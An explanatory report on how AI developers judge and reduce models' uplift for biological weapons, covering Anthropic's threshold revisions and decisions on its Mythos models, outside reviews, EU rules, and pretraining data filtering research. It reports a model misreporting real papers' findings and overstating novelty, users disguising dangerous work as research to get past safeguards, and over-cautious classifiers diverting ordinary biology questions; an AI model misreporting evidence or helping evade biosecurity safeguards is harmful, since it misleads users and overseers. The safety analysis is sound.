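A threshold such as "the model must not double a person's chance of success" would be easier to check than the word "significantly". But a ratio leaves out the number of attempts and the harm from each success. As before, *N* is the number of people who try, and *p₀* and *p₁* are their chances of success without and with the model. If each success does harm *H*, and the model changes neither *N* nor *H*, then

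additional expected harm = *N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*N*) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model (*p₀*) | 0.001% | 2% |
| Chance of success with the model (*p₁*) | 0.01% | 3% |
| Ratio (*p₁*/*p₀*) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Additional successes expected | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per success (*H*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
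| Additional deaths expected | 90 | 1,000 |

The model multiplies the novices' chances of success by ten and the experts' by only one and a half, but it adds about the same number of successes in each group, and the experts' added successes cause far more deaths. A rule against doubling anyone's chances would therefore flag the help the model gives novices but miss the more dangerous help it gives experts.

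The formula can also be turned round to find the ratio that corresponds to a fixed limit on harm. If the limit is *T* additional expected deaths, the highest acceptable ratio is

1 + *T* / (*N* × *p₀* × *H*).

With a limit of 100 deaths, the novices' ratio could rise to 11, but the experts' only to 1.05. No trial described so far could detect a 5% improvement in experts' chances.

An absolute difference fails for a similar reason. The novices' gain of 0.009 percentage points looks trivial, but it would add nine successes if 100,000 of them tried. If the model also encouraged more people to try, as Sandbrink suggested, and doubled the novices' attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, the additional expected deaths would rise from 90 to 190.

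Developers don't know most of these quantities, so they can't calculate a threshold this way, but they do reason about them informally. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic used an argument about *N* when it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

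### Anthropic's change to its novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for advanced weapons twice since introducing it in March 2025. The original covered models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 instead covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and it required the potential damage to be far beyond that of COVID-19.

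The current version dates from 26 May 2026, and Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 uses it. A model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic says it changed the wording to follow the threat more closely.

The revision made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, so significant help, such as saving a team months of work, is no longer enough. But the weapon now only has to be as destructive as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse. The expertise requirement matters more for current models because they don't meet it.

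In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. A team that already has its specialist could use a model to work faster or test more designs, and the current wording doesn't clearly cover this. Policies like this were originally meant to commit a company in advance to doing Y if a model could do X. Mowshowitz now expects any leading company to revise a threshold if a model has technically crossed it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't crossed one. He thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, but only on much stronger grounds than they now require, particularly when a release is near. Anthropic's revision took effect two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5. Changing the definition so close to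 a decision makes the decision harder for outsiders to trust, although the timing doesn't show that the release prompted the change.

### From Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but it came to think these could miss new risks or be too strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

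Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not make that case. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, citing the model's improved knowledge of weapons, without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the protections' blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

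By 2026, Anthropic was more willing to conclude that a model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview treats the threshold as probably crossed, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and concluded that it met CB-1 but not CB-2. It nevertheless restricted access to the model's dual-use research biology capabilities. It did not apply this restriction to the weaker Claude Opus 5 in July.

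Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September. On known weapons, it writes that it's difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, but that it had already treated less capable models as if they did. The automated tests supported this. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average.

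The model also did well on the automated tests for CB-2, which Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, a participant receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the values of others and designs new sequences that should score higher. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's lower threshold, the 75th percentile of those people, on both prediction and design. In the other test, the model used its own knowledge to predict which variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly, and beat a specialised protein model.

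Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient for judging CB-2. It based its negative conclusion mainly on its red-teamers' observations that the model's ideas and judgement were weak. They also found that the model almost never invented citations but sometimes misreported the findings of real papers. The model's plans ignored limits that users had specified, such as a small laboratory or a small staff. Better prompts and software reduced some of these faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

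The November judgement on Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

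Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but he asks how high the number would have had to be to change the verdict. Working days saved can't set that threshold without a standard task, since graders had estimated a far larger saving for Mythos 5 in June. He also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

### Evidence of danger or evidence of safety

With Opus 4, Anthropic acted because it could not show that the model was safe enough. With CB-2, it has to decide whether a list of weaknesses is enough to show that a model falls short of the threshold. When evidence is thin, a rule that requires proof of danger lets through a model that a rule requiring proof of safety would stop. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement therefore bias companies towards judging a threshold "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels that would trigger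 precautions sooner. Google DeepMind already uses similar "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before its critical level.

Extra safeguards are worthwhile if *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* is the expected harm the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* is the burden they impose, including the legitimate research they obstruct. To take an invented figure, if *L* is 50 times *C*, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever *q* exceeds 2%. A finding that a model is "unlikely" to have crossed the threshold would then still leave a good reason to apply them.

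The main objection is that nobody can prove a capable model safe, so the stricter rule would eventually apply the strongest safeguards to every new model. The threshold would no longer distinguish between models, and biologists would lose useful help even from those that posed little danger. This has partly happened with CB-1. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding safeguards are already in place. That seems sensible when the safeguards impose little burden, but the restrictions on research biology affect many more legitimate users.

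Anthropic's practice for Mythos 5 and 5.1 falls between the two rules, because the company expanded the safeguards without declaring CB-2. For most users, this gives much of the protection that declaring CB-2 would have. A formal declaration still matters to governments, because Anthropic's plan links CB-2 to its recommendations on detecting and responding to novel threats. If Anthropic holds those recommendations until a late declaration, policymakers will have less time to act on them.

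### Outside criticism of the Mythos 5.1 decision

MCNAIR agreed in its review that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision depended on subjective ratings that may have come from fewer than ten experts. MCNAIR wanted more experts. It also wanted new automated tests, because expert exercises may become too slow as models improve. It knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

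The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. MCNAIR estimated that, at market prices, the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's results give the reviewers' suspicion some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens, and reports of earlier attempts. But the reports may account for much of the gain, so the experiment does not show the effect of extra time alone.

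MCNAIR's most serious complaint was about independent review. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a nearly final model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that external testers contribute to its risk decisions, and outside specialists took part in the red-teaming. But those specialists rated the scenarios they had worked on, and no outsider appears to have checked whether the evidence as a whole justified the conclusion. MCNAIR proposed that a third party see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for an earlier Risk Report.

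Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. It suspects that the version the red-teamers used, which had no safeguards, had somewhat worse judgement than the released model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The argument that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold rests on its poor judgement, so if the released model has better judgement, it may be closer to the threshold than the exercises suggested.

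### Novices or experts

Most trials have tested novices, and the first thresholds concerned them too. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 standard as mainly a response to people with modest resources and expertise. There are many more novices than trained virologists, and a novice's chance of success without help is close to zero, so a model has more room to raise it.

Those who would rather measure uplift to experts point to the other terms in the formula. Experts are more likely to succeed even without the model, and could do more harm if they did. They can also use the model better because they catch more of its errors. Anthropic adds, in its account of the biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological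 weapons programmes.

Recent misuse gives some support to the argument for experts. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025, including cases of biological misuse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, those cases involved scientific researchers. The cases are poor evidence of how many experts and novices attempt misuse, because a company can report only the people it catches. A novice who gives up after a few refusals might never appear in such a report, and neither would an expert who hides their purpose well.

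The reply is that experts gain less. Specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that it did not supply ideas they lacked, and a model's answers help little if a person already knows most of what they contain. This argument is good for the very best specialists but weaker for trained biologists from other fields. In the crop-protection exercise, general biologists with Mythos 5.1 did nearly as well as plant-disease specialists. These biologists have laboratory skills that novices lack, they far outnumber world-leading specialists, and the model can fill the gaps in their knowledge. CB-1 covers undergraduates and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams, so neither describes one of these biologists working alone. If this middle group gains the most, a company could test novices and elite teams carefully and still underestimate the risk.

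### Comparing companies, and the EU's role

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 while continuing to treat such models as CB-1. The companies use different thresholds, so even ratings that look equivalent are of little use for comparing their models. OpenAI's High level requires only that a novice could create a known threat, while CB-1 also covers deploying it and requires the potential for catastrophe. A model could reach Critical by running a laboratory process without people, but CB-2 has no such provision.

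Even scores on the same test can depend on how a company runs it. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit newer models. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but a reader who compared one company's score on an old version with another's on a new one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

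The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the biological risks of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply, and the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that have not signed. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that these rules leave companies too much discretion. Companies can choose their own methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare the results. The Office also has little information about how companies respond to worrying findings before and after release.

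GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five. Companies would report uplift in a standard format and name the response that each capability threshold triggers. They would publish evaluations of how well their safeguards withstand biological misuse, and set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting incidents after release. They would also assess the versions they give to trusted users, which may carry different risks from the public product. GovAI notes that some of its proposals depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

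A standard format would be most useful if it required the raw counts, the baseline and a description of the participants. A regulator could then calculate either a ratio or a difference and see who the study left out. The format would not settle how much risk is acceptable, and companies could still set different thresholds. Linking thresholds to named responses would deal with Mowshowitz's complaint more directly, because a company that changed its definition shortly before a release would have to explain to a regulator which safeguards no longer applied. Some of the evidence would still have to go to the AI Office in confidence.

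## Excluding hazardous text from training data

Once a developer decides that a model gives too much help, the earliest place to reduce it is the training text. Most of the protections Anthropic promises at CB-1 limit who can use the model's knowledge, while data exclusion is meant to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. If it worked perfectly, a jailbreak or stolen weights would matter much less, because the model would have little hazardous biology to reveal. The difficulty is finding the hazardous text among hundreds of millions of documents without discarding a lot of ordinary biology.

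### How document filtering works

Most experiments so far filter whole documents, such as web pages or scientific papers. A classifier, which can be anything from a list of words to a large language model, scores each document on how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off.

The developer then has to replace the removed text. A model trained on less text might do worse at everything, and nobody could tell whether a lower score on a biology test came from the missing documents or from the shorter training. If general web pages replace scientific papers, the model trains on less science and may get worse at harmless biology for that reason alone.

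To measure the filter's effect, researchers train two models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the filtered text, with everything else the same. They give both models a test of hazardous or proxy knowledge and several tests of harmless knowledge. A good filter lowers the score on the first test and leaves the other scores unchanged. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so the published experiments use much smaller models.

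Every filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Precision is often low because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and a filter removes 98% of them and 1% of the rest. It removes 980 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 9%.

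Real filters have a similar problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

Lowering the cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more useful text. If keeping a hazardous document does harm *H* and removing a harmless one loses benefit *B*, the filter should remove a document when its probability of being hazardous is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the cut-off should be 10%. But nobody knows *H* for a single document, and it depends on what else gets through. If the same fact appears in 100 documents and the filter removes 98 of them, the model can still learn it from the other two. Shilov and colleagues worry that this problem will grow, because larger models need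 fewer examples to learn something.

### Anthropic's experiment of August 2025

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental attempt at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The researchers first built six classifiers.

| Classifier | How it decides |
|---|---|
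| Fine-tuned | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows written rules about what to flag |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned | Flags text that a model with extra training on harmful documents predicts much better than an ordinary model does |
| Loss comparison, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but the specialised model only sees harmful documents in its prompt |
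| Word pairs | A very cheap program learns which words and pairs of words suggest harmful text |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely names from a prepared list occur |

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without safeguards produced harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. The team then calculated an F1 score for every classifier except name matching, which was only meant to catch some kinds of harmful text. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is high only if both are high. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

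Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned everything with the small fine-tuned classifier. They tried it alone, with name matching, and with the prompted classifier as a second step.

The two-step filter, which added the classifier with the best F1 score, performed worst. Models trained on text it had filtered scored slightly higher on the hazardous test than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Each synthetic document answered a single exam question, whereas a web page or a paper can contain a few relevant sentences among pages of other material. They also think harmfulness may be too subtle to define in written instructions, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. Name matching did not consistently help, so they used the fine-tuned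 classifier alone.

For the main comparison, the team drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. The calculation subtracts the 25% that a model would score by guessing among four options:

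(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33.

Without subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the reduction would be 2.9/33.7, or about 9%. The corrected figure is the better measure because a model that only guesses will still average 25%, whatever text is filtered out. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which makes *k* about 12% for the unfiltered model and 8% for the filtered one. By this estimate, the filter removed a third of the small amount the model knew. If the margins are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

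Tests of natural science, general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss at the chosen cut-off, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear effect. When the team filtered more aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can remove some hazardous knowledge with almost no measurable loss of other abilities, but the reduction was modest. The unfiltered model also scored so close to chance on the hazardous questions that a larger effect would have been hard to see. Because the hazardous score combines several kinds of weapon, it doesn't show how much of the reduction was in biology.

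### The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on biology and removed much more. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Their full filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on proxy topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, are kept. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Because it reads only about 8% of the documents, the classifier needed only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

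For the strong version, the team removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage that used more specialised, higher-quality text. For the weak version, the team filtered the pretraining text in the same way but used the classifier in the final stage. The classifier cleared almost half of the documents flagged there, so only 4.96% were removed. The team replaced the removed documents with cleared ones, which are about harmless biology, to keep the share of science in the training text similar.

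The filtered models scored close to chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options. With the options visible, they still did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Clues in the options may explain the difference between the two formats. Outside biology, the filtered models showed no overall loss on 53 subjects from a standard academic test or on tests of common sense and reading.

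This effect is much larger than Anthropic's, probably partly because of the choice of filter. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text in order to miss as little hazardous material as possible, while Chen and colleagues picked a cut-off at which no scores on harmless tasks fell significantly. The models and tests also differed, so filter strictness alone can't explain the difference in results. Because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training early, their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. A near-chance score for a weak model doesn't guarantee one for a frontier model, which could infer more from the biology that remains.

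O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the proxy documents, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with drastic changes that kept bringing in school-level cell biology. They then mixed these into the final stage of training. This didn't suppress the knowledge any better than filtering did, as the unexpected rise in test scores suggested. They suspect that the documents failed to give the model a coherent set of false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each one separately. An earlier Anthropic experiment with false documents succeeded, so a more careful design might still work, though a model with convincing false beliefs about biology could also mislead honest users.

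Filtering appears to work better for removing facts than for changing attitudes. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to limit a model's knowledge of virology but needs other methods to influence whether it complies with harmful requests.

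### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole paper even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. If a model can learn from such short fragments, a document filter must either leave hazardous ones in or discard a lot of harmless text along with them.

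Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, which is closely related. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, the model still reads medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces each one so the model never sees it. Blanking removes more information but leaves gaps in the sentences.

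A word like "virus" may be about medicine or computers, so the classifier has to use the words on both sides. Training it required examples with a label on every token. Rathi and Radford obtained these using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture whole phrases. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that takes less compute to run on the full corpus.

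The researchers compared the methods by measuring loss, which is low when a model predicts text well. The effective compute slowdown is *C*/*C₀*, where *C* is the computation used to train a filtered model and *C₀* is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, blanking out tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

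These ratios make the difference look larger than it is, because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If, for illustration, loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model's loss is 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 means it is 19% higher. The largest model also used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, so the figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

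Other tests support the ranking without relying on that calculation. Models with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but those with token filtering did worse on a third set and gave much worse answers to patients' questions, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The researchers also varied the share of text they removed, between 3% and 50%, and token filtering consistently did less damage to biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

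Both methods also became more effective as the models grew. A plausible reason is that a small model mainly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns specialised facts, which it can't learn if the relevant text is missing. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. It is still unclear whether the trend holds for biological design tools. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* set out to test this with protein models of several sizes.

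The main weakness of filtering is its sensitivity to mislabelled text. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the cut-off, which removed nearly all the medical text and a lot of other material, and training a larger model that could still learn the other subjects from what remained. But aggressive filtering made models of a given size worse at everything. Hazardous biology would also be harder to label than medicine, because fewer people can recognise it and the boundary is less clear. The classifier detects text about a subject, which isn't always the text that makes a model more capable in it, so a filter that otherwise works well could miss some influential passages.

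### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Another group of methods trains the model on hazardous text but controls which weights store the resulting knowledge. Gradients determine how each batch of text changes the weights. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which restricts the gradients so that hazardous text changes only certain weights. At the end of training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which ideally removes the hazardous knowledge.

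The method's main advantage is that it can tolerate missing labels. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject tends to change them more than other weights, even if the text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They found that their method still worked when only half the target text was labelled, whereas a filter would have left the other half in the training data.

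Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version that divides text into three groups. Text that the classifier confidently labels as hazardous can change only the reserved weights. For text confidently labeled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off during training, so that the model learns to work without them. Uncertain text trains the whole model as usual. In an early test, the team removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. Their method removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, though the model also became somewhat worse at English.

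They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used the new method to remove its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the new method removed more biology than either filter, but the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. The experiment removed the whole of biology, which no developer would want to do. Separating a small hazardous part of virology from the rest is harder, and this result gives little evidence of whether the method could do this.

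*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developers who want to offer different models to different users. The method adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, trains the virology module and, some of the time, the shared part of the model. The developer can later switch the module on for vetted virologists and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

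The team tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. A single training run produced a model that could closely match five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of these subjects and four with one each, using a fifth of the training compute. The modules can also be used together, so four of them allow 2⁴, or 16, combinations. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method performed close to data filtering and removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models.

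Roland and colleagues measure removal by what fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it reached the same loss. A value of 1 means that removal had no effect, and 0 would be perfect. When only half the text had labels, their method scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Even with the module off, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Much of that ability is probably a general command of scientific English, which helps with any paper, but the model was still far from ignorant of the removed subjects. The score can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's slowdown, which compares models of different sizes rather than stages of one training run.

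No one has published a test of any of these methods on a frontier model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it targeted unwanted behaviour in models that had already completed pretraining. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would preserve the separation. They expect some developers to be reluctant to accept the extra complexity.

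A simpler way to go beyond filtering is to actively suppress the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which again stood in for hazardous material. The main aim was to find out whether this would make the knowledge harder to restore. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep learning from, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

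### What developers disclose

Several developers say they filter hazardous material from their training data. Rathi and Radford describe basic filtering as part of the safety process at most frontier companies, and Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among those that have mentioned it. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter is thorough or just a short list of blocked words.

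Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a filter looks for could point readers towards hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed for a similar reason. But they published the share of documents removed, the compute used for filtering and the change in test scores, none of which would help an attacker.

Makers of biological design tools have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Such exclusions are easier to define for genomes and proteins because databases already record which organism a sequence comes from. Developers have no similar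 record of which paragraphs on the web are hazardous.

Vague disclosure can cause misunderstanding, as happened with Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model was less capable than Mythos 5 at cyberattacks "(and bio threats), in part by avoiding relevant training". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but makes no similar statement about biology. The model's system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" without naming any subject that Anthropic removed.

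The scores show no sign that Anthropic held back the model's ability in biology either. Opus 5 outscored Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life-science tests, and the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 0.47 to 0.59. Mowshowitz may have meant his remark about training to apply only to cyberattacks, since that is the only subject he mentions when he repeats it.

Avoiding training on certain cyberattack tasks is different from excluding text about cyberattacks, because a model that never practised hacking during training may still have read a great deal about it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved substantially at cyber tasks anyway, because it had become more capable in general. The same could happen in biology if a developer removed only the most obviously hazardous text and the model became better at reasoning from the rest.

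### The cost to legitimate biology

The most serious objection to filtering is that it can't remove enough hazardous biology without also removing knowledge that doctors, students and vaccine researchers need. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that the two kinds of knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so neither a word list nor broad removal of knowledge can separate them. A narrow filter leaves most of the related science, from which a capable model may work out the missing parts. A broad filter prevents this but makes the model a poor assistant for biologists.

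The experiments partly support this objection. Anthropic's mild filter did no measurable harm to the model's other abilities but left two thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge intact. When the team filtered more aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell first. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more hazardous knowledge, but their test of harmless biology covered only school and college material. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous test. This sensibly avoided counting the same questions as both a benefit and a harm, but it meant they didn't measure the damage in the fields where it was likely to be greatest. A filtered model could do well on their test of harmless biology and still be of little use to someone developing a vaccine.

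*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes labelling hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. During additional pretraining, the developer puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence so that the model learns to distinguish hazardous material from the rest. The model can then refuse questions about the marked material and answer others. This preserves legitimate biology knowledge better than removal does, but it gives up the main advantage of filtering. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained with such markers still acquires the hazardous knowledge, so a jailbreak might bring it out.

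Supporters of filtering can answer part of the objection, because crude filters cause some of the losses. The experiments suggest ways to reduce them, such as replacing hazardous documents with harmless biology, using a second classifier to rescue documents that a word search has wrongly flagged, or removing single passages instead of whole papers. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem. That seems right for documents that a better classifier would recognise as harmless. Better classification doesn't help with dual-use material, where the same paragraph is useful to a vaccine researcher and to an attacker, and Rathi and Radford accept that filtering such material is hard to get right.

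For dual-use material, supporters of filtering suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted biologists one that has also learned the excluded text. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. The modules that Roland and colleagues designed would provide both versions within a single model. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest giving everyone the filtered model but letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the excluded material. This is possible because a filtered model can still use information it is given.

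How well this works depends on who counts as a vetted biologist. A researcher at a large institute could probably get access easily. A student, a doctor in a small clinic or a scientist in a country the developer knows little about might not, even if their work is legitimate. The developer would also have to protect the full model from theft and misuse, so it would still need most of the safeguards that filtering was supposed to make less important.

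The drawbacks of filtering also have to be weighed against those of the alternatives, because deployment classifiers hinder legitimate biology too. When a user asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about certain biological subjects, the system passes the question to a less capable model. Anthropic reports that an update reduced these transfers by about 85%, mainly for everyday questions about health and education, but the system still transfers questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are much the same subjects in which a filtered model would be weak. Anthropic could correct an overcautious classifier with an update, whereas a developer that has filtered too much has to train the model further.

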